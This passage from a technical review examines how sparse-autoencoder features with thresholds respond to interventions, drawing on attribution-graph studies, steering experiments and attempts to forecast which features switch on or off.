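A small slope shows only that a small change has little effect, so Farnik and colleagues also tested large changes. They took pairs of active features, varied the input feature's value from zero to at least 5 while holding the other input features fixed, and recorded the output feature's value. Of the 10,000 resulting functions, 88% were linear and 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, with a flat part at zero, a jump and a sloping line. The other 2% had different shapes, mostly close to linear. Curvature was therefore a minor problem in these MLPs, and most departures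 from a straight line came from the cut-off.

In a second test, they subtracted 1 from the input feature's value, which has a median of 2.5, and compared the change in the output with the slope. The two nearly matched for 97.7% of 10 million pairs in Pythia-410m. In the smaller Pythia-70m, 97.5% of pairs matched, 0.4% were scattered outliers, and 2.1% formed a distinct cluster where the slope was close to zero but the output changed a lot. This happened because the output features were close to their jumps, and subtracting 1 from the input pushed them into the flat part at zero. B is the same kind of case, with a weak connection to the steering direction but an even smaller margin.

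An error rate of 2.1% per pair is higher than it looks. Each input feature is paired with 32 active output features, so subtracting 1 from one input feature would switch off about 0.7 of them on average. Training also pushes most slopes towards zero, so many of the correct predictions are presumably for pairs in which the output feature barely changes.

Both tests cover only output features that were already active. In the steering example, they would include A and B but not C and D, so they can't show how often a change switches on an inactive feature. They also cover one MLP at a time, without attention or normalisation. Pythia uses an older type of MLP, while most recent models use gated MLPs, which multiply two signals together and may respond less linearly.

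### How circuit tracing treats thresholds

Circuit tracing follows the influence of features across many layers. Ameisen and colleagues remove most of the nonlinearity by replacing the MLPs with transcoder features and freezing attention and normalisation. They also add the reconstruction errors back as constants, so the simplified model reproduces every activation and output of the original on the prompt studied. They compare the simplified model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

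They draw the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible outputs. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = f_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ is the slope of the target's pre-activation with respect to the source's value. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation.

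Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1.0 has incoming edges of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.3. Its pre-activation is 1.1, so it is active. Removing the source of the 0.6 edge lowers the pre-activation to 0.5 and switches the feature off, which changes its value by 1.1. The edge gives the source's contribution to the pre-activation, but it understates the effect of removing the source on the feature's value by almost half.

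Because scores are sums, no threshold can pick out certain patterns in a single step. For example, suppose a feature should be active only on additions with the answer 5, and its score is the sum of one contribution from each number. The scores for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as the scores for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. If the first two scores exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must as well, so the feature would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. Ameisen and colleagues found intermediate features that get around this limit, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

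### Testing the graph with perturbations

An attribution graph describes the simplified model, so Ameisen and colleagues check it against the original. In their main procedure, which they call constrained patching, they:

1. change the values of one or more features, often to the negative of the original value;
2. calculate what the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers would be with this change, and hold them at those values;
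3. run the original model onwards from the last layer in the range, with its attention patterns still frozen;
4. compare the later features and the model's answer with the graph.

In one test with the prompt "calc: 36+59=", suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 also suppressed the later features for 6 + 9 and for a sum ending in 5. The features for the approximate size of the answer were mostly unaffected. The model's output changed from 95 to 98.

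Some of the agreement in such tests is automatic. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same fixed weights that give the edge between them, so the graph is almost certain to predict that effect correctly. Checking whether the effect continues as predicted through further features is a better test of the graph.

To measure this more broadly, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The graphs therefore rank the effects fairly well, but a rank correlation doesn't test their size. The targets were also features in the graph, so they had all been active before the ablation.

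In another check, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the simplified and original models in the same way and compared how their activations changed. The simplified model could switch on new features in this check. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The changes differed more in size than in direction, which the researchers suspect is due to the frozen normalisation. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so the check excludes any effect of a perturbation on where the model attends.

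Ameisen and colleagues often had to use stronger interventions than expected. Setting a feature to zero frequently changed the answer too little, and one feature in an acronym task had a visible effect only at −5 times its original value. They think a single feature captures only part of the mechanism it belongs to. Stronger interventions are also more likely to push other features across their thresholds, so the graph's forecasts are less reliable in these tests.

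### Features that the graph leaves out

C and D would not appear in an attribution graph, because they are inactive before the intervention. Only about a hundred of the millions of features are active on a token, so leaving out the inactive ones keeps the graphs manageable. The public tool *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) also computes the effects of active features only.

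Ameisen and colleagues list this as a limitation, because an answer can depend on a feature being suppressed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people and other known entities switch off a group of "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone unfamiliar, we therefore need to explain why the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the standard graph has no nodes for them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking for features active on at least one of the two.

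They also suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the simplified model, the condition follows from the edge weights. Ablating source $s$ removes its contribution $A_{s\to t}$, so an inactive feature $t$ with margin $m_t$ switches on directly if

$$-A_{s\to t} > |m_t|.$$

C would qualify if any single source lowers its score by more than 0.02, while D would need one that lowers it by more than 0.80. The list could therefore fill up with features like C, which are close to their thresholds for no interesting reason. In five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, Li found that zeroing even one feature changed the next layer's active set in 74% to 89% of cases. To be useful, the list would probably also have to rank candidates by their effect on the answer.

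### Patching only a feature's change

Researchers also use interventions to test whether a feature caused a model to respond differently to two inputs. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, studied MedGemma 4B, a model that answers questions about medical images and sometimes changes its answer when a question about the same X-ray is reworded. In a JumpReLU autoencoder with 16,384 features, they found a feature that responds to formal wording. Its value was between 280 and 386 for questions such as "Is there evidence of X?" and at most 50 for casual ones such as "Can you see X?".

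To test whether this feature caused the changed answers, they removed only the difference in its value between the original question and the paraphrase:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{para}} - \big(f_i^{\text{para}} - f_i^{\text{orig}}\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Passing on the full reconstruction instead would also remove the reconstruction error $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{para}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{para}}$. This would add $-\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{r}$ to the score of every feature $j$ at that layer, which can flip features with small margins. The error is rarely negligible. The autoencoder in this experiment left only 0.54% of the variance unexplained, but the typical error is still about 7% of the activation's typical distance from its mean, because variance is a squared quantity. Patching with the full reconstruction produced 2.4 times as much variance in control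 experiments. *Qwen-Scope* and *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also steer by adding a decoder direction to the original activation, and the latter gives the reconstruction error as its reason.

In 158 cases where a paraphrase had changed the answer, the patch undid an average of 45% of the shift in the model's preference between yes and no, and it restored the original answer in 23. The same patch had almost no effect in 158 cases where the answer had stayed the same. The feature therefore contributes to many of the changed answers but seldom accounts for a change by itself.

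Change-only patching can remove too much when a feature is near its threshold. Suppose C's score is 0.98 on the original and 1.005 on the paraphrase. Its value rises from 0 to 1.005, so the patch subtracts 1.005 times its decoder direction, although the score rose by only 0.025. If C's encoder and decoder directions have a dot product of 1, its score falls to zero, far below the 0.98 it had on the original, so the patch has removed something that both inputs shared. The effect is probably small for the formal-wording feature, whose value rose by 268 in one case, but it could be large for features that barely cross their thresholds.

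Li's measurements suggest that, in autoencoders with hard cut-offs, the part of the activation that a feature described commonly moves into the reconstruction error when the feature switches off, so the activation changes less than the features do. In the public TopK pairs, Li added up the decoder contributions of all the features that flipped after an intervention. The total was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the change in the activation, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. In a pair of ReLU autoencoders, which have no jump at the threshold, the total was only 0.045 times as long.

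## How well feature responses have been predicted

Researchers have tried to forecast how features respond to changes elsewhere in a model, but their forecasts have had different targets:

- a feature's score, or something close to it, before any threshold applies;
- a feature's average value over many tokens;
- the number of features that an intervention disturbs;
- the active set after the intervention.

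A forecast can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the earlier steering example, every threshold was 1.0 and steering moved the scores of A, B, C and D to 2.05, 0.95, 1.005 and 0.70, which left A and C active. Suppose the forecast scores had been 2.00, 1.02, 0.97 and 0.72. These are off by at most 0.07 and explain 99% of the variance in the true scores. The forecast average value of the four features is also nearly right, at 0.755 instead of 0.764. But the forecast active set is A and B, the same as before steering, so the forecast misses both flips. Even if we correctly forecast that two features would change by more than 0.05, we wouldn't know which two, or whether they would switch on or off.

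A forecast can also be good at predicting whether a feature is active but poor at predicting how strongly it will respond. If a feature scores between 8 and 12 on texts about its concept and below −5 on all others, a forecast that is typically off by 2 gives little information about the strength of the response, but it will almost always be right about whether the feature is active.

### Scores at a later layer

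Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, forecast a continuous quantity. They fitted linear maps that take the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and predict it for the same token $k$ layers later:

$$\hat{\mathbf{v}}_{\ell+k} = \mathbf{T}\,\mathbf{v}_\ell + \mathbf{b}.$$

They graded a map on a particular feature by projecting the true and predicted vectors onto the feature's decoder direction. They then compared the two projections across tokens using $R^2$, the share of the variance that the prediction explains.

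For target layer 10, many features had an $R^2$ above 0.95 when the map spanned one or four layers. Scores mostly fell as the distance grew, and they were lower in later layers even over short distances. Szablewski and Masiak interpret a high score as a sign that the residual stream carries the feature forward, and a low score as a sign that later layers compute it afresh. The results for target layer 21 don't fit this interpretation, because the average $R^2$ was lowest at a distance of ten layers and then rose again as the source layer moved further back. Szablewski and Masiak have no explanation for this yet, and they tested only one model.

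Even with an $R^2$ of 0.95, a forecast can make many errors about which features are active. Suppose a feature's scores follow a bell curve and exceed its threshold on 0.4% of inputs, about the average rate in the Gemma 2 9B autoencoder discussed earlier. A linear forecast with that $R^2$ would miss about 35% of the inputs on which the feature is active, and the feature would be inactive on about 20% of the inputs the forecast marked as active. This happens because the forecast's typical error is 22% of the scores' standard deviation, and most of the active scores are only slightly above the threshold. Real features often have more very high scores than a bell curve would give, which makes them easier to predict.

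Predictions based on the decoder direction face a further problem, because the threshold applies to a score computed with the encoder direction. In the earlier absorption example, the "starts with S" feature scores 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short", although the projection onto its decoder direction is 1 for both. With any threshold between 0 and 1, a perfect forecast of the projection would wrongly predict that the feature switches on for "short".

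The maps also describe ordinary text, whereas steering can produce activations that ordinary text rarely does. Szablewski and Masiak tested a different intervention, replacing the model's activations with the predicted ones at 5 of 256 positions. When the predictions came from ten layers earlier, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose 7.1% as much as when they set the activations to zero. When the predictions came from fewer than five layers earlier, it rose less than 1.2% as much. Setting activations to zero is very destructive, so this is a lenient standard, but the result suggests that the maps preserve most of what the model needs. The experiment didn't test whether the maps can predict the effect of a steering vector.

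### Average activations

An older study forecast the effects of steering directly, but only on average. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured the effect of a steering vector on Gemma 2 2B in three steps:

1. They added the vector to the residual stream at layer 12 and let the model write short texts.
2. They fed these texts back through the model and encoded the activations at layer 12 with a Gemma Scope JumpReLU autoencoder of 16,384 features.
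3. They averaged each feature's value over all texts and positions, and subtracted the average for texts written without steering.

They repeated this for 50,000 steering vectors, which they took from the decoder of a larger autoencoder for the same layer. From these pairs they fitted a linear map,

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{x}\mathbf{M} + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the steering vector and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the predicted change in every feature's average.

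A linear map can work here even though JumpReLU has a jump, because different tokens cross the threshold at different points. Take a feature with a threshold of 1.0 whose scores on 1,000 tokens are spread evenly between 0 and 2. It is active on half of them, and its average value is 0.75. Raising every score by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the value on about 500 tokens, or 5 in total. It also switches the feature on for about five more tokens, where the value jumps from 0 to about 1.0, adding another 5. The average therefore rises by about 0.01. Raising every score by 0.02 raises the average by about 0.02, so the average changes almost linearly with the scores.

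Half of that rise comes from flips, which a gradient forecast leaves out. Chalnev and colleagues fitted their map to measured changes, so it can include this half. But averaging removes the differences between tokens, and the map can't recover them. An average rise of 0.01 could mean that the feature switched on at a value of 1.0 for ten tokens in a thousand, or that it grew slightly stronger where it was already active.

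The averages also mix steering's direct effect on features with the effect of the different words a steered model writes. One feature responds to the name of a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write years, so the features whose averages rose included several for the digits of a year. The largest rise, more than three times the next, was in a feature without a clear meaning that is active on 45% of tokens. These results are useful for understanding how steering changes a model's writing, but they don't show which features would be active at a given token if the text stayed the same.

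The main evidence for the map's accuracy is indirect. Chalnev and colleagues used the map to construct steering vectors that should raise one chosen feature and disturb the others as little as possible. A language model rated the steered texts for coherence and for how well they kept to the intended topic, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. The new vectors averaged 0.360 over nine topics, compared with 0.129 for ordinary decoder directions and 0.217 for vectors made from contrasting prompts. The map therefore contains useful information about the direction of average effects. It contains less information about how a vector's effects change with its strength, because the researchers scaled each training vector until it raised the steered model's loss by the same amount.

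### Counting disturbed features

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether one can predict which features will cause the most disturbance when used for steering. The study covers 300 features from each of four combinations of model and autoencoder. For each feature, Duan added one unit of its decoder direction at the last token of a text, counted how many features in a later layer's autoencoder changed by more than 0.05, and averaged the count over a mixture of texts.

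The forecasts used only facts available before steering, including how closely other decoder directions cluster around the feature's own, how often the feature is active, which other features tend to be active with it, and how strongly its decoder direction directly affects the model's output. A linear model combined these, and Duan tested it on features not used to fit it. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that the forecast ordered the features perfectly. The last column gives the average gain over a forecast from activation strength alone, across eight measures including the count.

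| Model | Activation function | Steered layer → later layer | Rank correlation for the count | Average gain, eight measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | ReLU | 8 → 10 | 0.556 | 0.249 |
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | 4 → 5 | 0.613 | 0.299 |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 12 → 16 | 0.381 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 16 → 20 | 0.631 | 0.386 |

The forecasts were informative in every setting, but the best single predictor of the count was the crowding of decoder directions in GPT-2 and the direct effect on the output in Llama. A formula fitted to one autoencoder may therefore be of little use for another.

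Duan also ranked unseen features and steered with those predicted to be cleanest and messiest. In GPT-2, the clean group disturbed an average of 12.1 later features and the messy group 15.1. Some features affect the output more strongly than others, so Duan then divided each count by the size of that effect. On this measure, the clean group caused 13% less disturbance than the messy group in GPT-2, 26% less in Llama and 4% less in Gemma. In Pythia, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The groups had only 25 to 32 features each.

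The count measures different things under different activation functions. A ReLU feature that switches on with a value of 0.03 isn't counted, because the change is below the 0.05 cutoff. A JumpReLU feature with a threshold above 0.05 is counted every time it switches on or off, even if its score barely moved. The count also includes features that stay active but change slightly in value, such as from 2.00 to 2.06, so it doesn't separate switching from ordinary changes in strength. It covers only a fixed panel of frequently active features, which leaves out the rarer ones that make up most of a dictionary.

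### The steering strength that a feature needs

*Look Before You Steer* forecasts how much steering is needed to change a model's behaviour. For each feature, it finds the smallest coefficient on a fixed grid that raises the model's refusal rate on a set of 100 prompts by at least 10 percentage points. The main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. Negative correlations in the table mean that features with higher neighbour density tended to need less steering. The correlations cover only features that reached the 10-point increase.

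| Model and layer | Activation function | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | JumpReLU | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | JumpReLU | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | JumpReLU | −0.125 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | JumpReLU | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | JumpReLU | −0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | BatchTopK | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | BatchTopK | −0.220 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | BatchTopK | about 0 |

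The predictors rank features better than they predict the coefficient. In the four Gemma conditions with the most reliable data, a regression on all the predictors had an $R^2$ between −0.01 and 0.07 on unseen features, little better than guessing the average. This is partly because the grid of coefficients was coarse: most features in the 2B model at layer 20 needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5. The automatic refusal test also added noise by missing more than 40% of refusals.

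A refusal rate is also a poor measure of which features are active, because a model's behaviour can change while the steered feature is still below its threshold, like D in the earlier example, or stay the same while many features switch on or off.

### Whether the activation function is to blame

JumpReLU gave the weakest results in Duan's study and the strongest in *Look Before You Steer*. The two studies measured different things, so these results don't contradict each other. Neither study shows how the activation function affected its results, because both changed the language model whenever they changed the type of autoencoder.

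Other conditions also differed between models in Duan's study. The later layer was one layer away in Pythia, two in GPT-2 and four in Gemma and Llama. The steering coefficient was always 1, but a unit of steering had very different effects across models. For the features chosen for the final test, it typically changed the model's output scores by a vector of length 3 to 4 in GPT-2, about 13 in Llama and more than 30 in Pythia. Duan acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of the model from those of the autoencoder.

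Llama had the best results of the four even though TopK also has a jump, which is evidence against the idea that a hard cut-off makes forecasts fail. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the public Llama autoencoders as trained with TopK and then converted to JumpReLU, so the difference between the two may be even smaller than their labels suggest.

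Cho and colleagues show that comparisons between families of autoencoders can be misleading, even for the same language model. They studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangular". Two autoencoders can each have such a feature for the same word. The researchers ablated each feature and measured how far its word fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

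| Autoencoders compared | Matched pairs | Average fall in rank |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and Gemma Scope's JumpReLU, on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B | 627 | 278 and 196 |
| TopK and JumpReLU with the same width and training recipe, on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B | 142 | 200 and 311 |

The second row suggests that each feature matters more to the model when features have thresholds than when they are chosen by rank, while the first row suggests the opposite. Both rows compare features from the same layer of the same language model, but the second also holds the dictionary size and the training recipe fixed, so it is the better test of the activation function. However, it covers only one layer of one model, and BatchTopK isn't quite the same as TopK.

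Cho and colleagues found clearer evidence that the recipe matters. They compared a JumpReLU autoencoder from Gemma Scope with one that other researchers had trained for the same layer. On a scale where each unit is a doubling, the median damage from ablating a feature was 0.51 for Gemma Scope and 2.06 for the other. Both use JumpReLU, so the activation function can't explain the difference. Cho and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is that Gemma Scope fixes every decoder direction at length one.

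Even the controlled result depends on the measure. Cho and colleagues also recorded how much an ablation lowered the model's raw score for the word. For JumpReLU, the average drop was about 0.04 at L0 values of 14, 26 and 95. For TopK, it was 0.152 at $k = 25$ and fell steadily to 0.036 at $k = 100$. By this measure, TopK features with a small $k$ matter more than JumpReLU features, the reverse of the result for rank.

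These experiments measure the effects of ablations rather than forecast them, but forecasts have the same problem. To find out whether JumpReLU makes later features harder to predict, one would have to train autoencoders that differ only in their activation function on the same layers of the same model, then forecast the effects of the same interventions in each.

### One feature, different effects

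Another obstacle, besides the thresholds, is that the effect of an intervention can depend heavily on the text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measured this for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026). They ablated features active in at least eight texts, using up to 64 texts per feature, and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. If a feature had one fixed effect, these changes would all point in roughly the same direction, whatever their size.

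This almost never happened. They selected one group of features for their role in linking cities to countries, where a fixed effect seems most likely. Only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data had a single consistent direction:

| Activation function | Features with enough data | One consistent direction | Looser pattern with a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36% |
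| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30% |

(Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries of increasing size.) A second group consisted of 239 features that support operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Only three of them had a consistent direction, because copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise the scores of different words.

ReLU has no jump, yet of the three it had the smallest share of features with a consistent direction. Context dependence must therefore have other sources, such as the attention and MLP layers after the intervention. The study didn't include JumpReLU, and its categories depend on cut-offs that Hoang and colleagues chose, so the exact counts matter less than how rare consistent effects are.

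Duan's measurements show a similar problem in some models. In the final test, the average cosine between a feature's effect on one text and its mean effect, ignoring sign, was 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia for the groups predicted to be clean and messy, but about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama.

A forecast that assigns one number to each feature, such as how crowded its decoder direction is or how often it is active, uses the same number for every text. These numbers can help predict the average count of disturbed features, but they can't explain why steering switches a later feature on in one text and leaves it off in another. Predicting the active set requires information about the particular text, beginning with how far each feature's score is from its threshold before the intervention.

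### Training features to be more predictable

Instead of building better forecasts for existing features, one can train features that are easier to forecast. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the features at each layer to predict the active features at the next. The procedure for one layer is:

1. Encode the activation and keep the 32 features with the highest scores.
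2. Decode them into a prediction of the next layer's activation.
3. Encode this prediction with the next layer's encoder, and again keep the top 32.
4. Compare the result $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ with the features $\mathbf{z}$ that the next layer really has, using the loss $\|\hat{\mathbf{z}}-\mathbf{z}\|^2$.

Training starts at the last layer, which learns to match the model's output, and works backwards. While one layer trains, the layer after it stays fixed, so training can't lower the loss by making the target easier.

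The loss compares predicted and true scores after the cut-off, so it heavily penalises predicting the wrong active features. Suppose only one feature may be active, and the true scores at the next layer are 1.05 for B and 0.98 for C. If the predicted scores are 1.00 for B and 1.02 for C, the prediction selects C, and the loss is $1.05^2 + 1.02^2 = 2.14$. If the predicted score for C is 0.96 instead, the prediction selects B, and the loss is only 0.0025. A loss computed on the scores before the cut-off would be almost the same for both predictions.

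The gradient is still less informative than the loss. When the prediction wrongly selects C, training lowers C's predicted score but doesn't raise B's, because the gradient for an inactive feature is zero. B is selected only once C's score has fallen far enough.

Kaneko and colleagues tested the method on eight language models and found closer links between features at adjacent layers than with seven other methods. They measured the links mainly from the products of decoder and encoder directions, which leave out biases and the TopK cut-off. They note that these measures overlap with what the method was trained to do, and they give more weight to their steering and ablation tests. The results also leave a gap for forecasts after an intervention, because the features are trained to predict the next layer on ordinary text and steering could break the links formed in training.

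Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, take a different approach and remove the predictable part of the later activation before training its autoencoder. They first fit a linear map from an earlier layer to a later one, much like the maps of Szablewski and Masiak. The later autoencoder then learns to reconstruct only what the map fails to explain:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{later}} - (\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{earlier}} + \mathbf{c}).$$

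Suppose we steer the model by adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ at the earlier layer, and the later activation changes by $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{v}$, as the linear map predicts. The two changes in the formula cancel, so $\mathbf{r}$ stays the same and every later feature keeps its score. No feature flips, however close it is to its threshold. Features can flip only because of the part of the response that the map doesn't capture. That part is also the hardest to predict, so the method should reduce the number of flips without making the remaining ones easier to predict.

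Poduval and colleagues didn't test this directly. They replaced the activations at several layers with reconstructions and asked whether the total damage to the model equalled the sum of the damage from each layer alone:

$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell\in S}\Delta_{\{\ell\}}.$$

Here $\Delta_S$ is the increase in the model's loss when the layers in $S$ are replaced together. If replacing two layers separately raises the loss by 0.3 and 0.2, and replacing both raises it by 0.4, the value is 0.4 − (0.3 + 0.2) = −0.1. A value of zero means the joint effect equals the sum of the separate ones.

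In Pythia-1.4B, with four layers replaced, the values for ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders were far below zero, especially at low $k$. With the new method they were much closer to zero from $k = 80$ upwards, though its reconstructions explained less of the variance in the activations (78–86%, compared with 82–90%). When each layer's replacement also affected the next, the model still predicted text better with the new method at $k = 160$ and 320, but worse at very low $k$. The effects of replacing whole layers therefore became more predictable, but this does not show whether the same holds for single features that cross a threshold.

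### Scoring a forecast of the active set

The share of active features that a forecast would get right has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from an $R^2$ for projections or a rank correlation for counts. Li's forecast for TopK autoencoders, mentioned earlier, predicts the active set, and the same approach would suit JumpReLU.

The natural measures are precision (the share of features forecast to be active that are active), recall (the share of active features that the forecast includes) and the overlap between the forecast and active sets. A useless forecast can score well on all three, because most features don't switch on or off. Suppose 70 features are active before an intervention and 70 afterwards, with seven switching off and seven switching on. The table compares a forecast of no change with one that correctly predicts four of the seven features that switch off and four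 of the seven that switch on, but also predicts three switches of each kind that don't happen.

| Forecast | Precision | Recall | Overlap | Flips caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 90% | 90% | 0.82 | 0 of 14 |
| Predicts 14 flips, 8 correctly | 91% | 91% | 0.84 | 8 of 14 |

The second forecast is far more informative, but its precision and recall are only about one point higher, and accuracy over a whole dictionary would hardly change. A fair test would therefore score the flips separately and include the forecast of no change as a baseline.

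An evaluation of these predictions would also report the errors in the predicted scores, especially for features near their thresholds, because a forecast can miss a feature switching on or off for different reasons. With a threshold of 1, an error of 5 means the forecast of the model's response was poor, while an error of 0.02 means the forecast was good but the feature was too close to its threshold to call.
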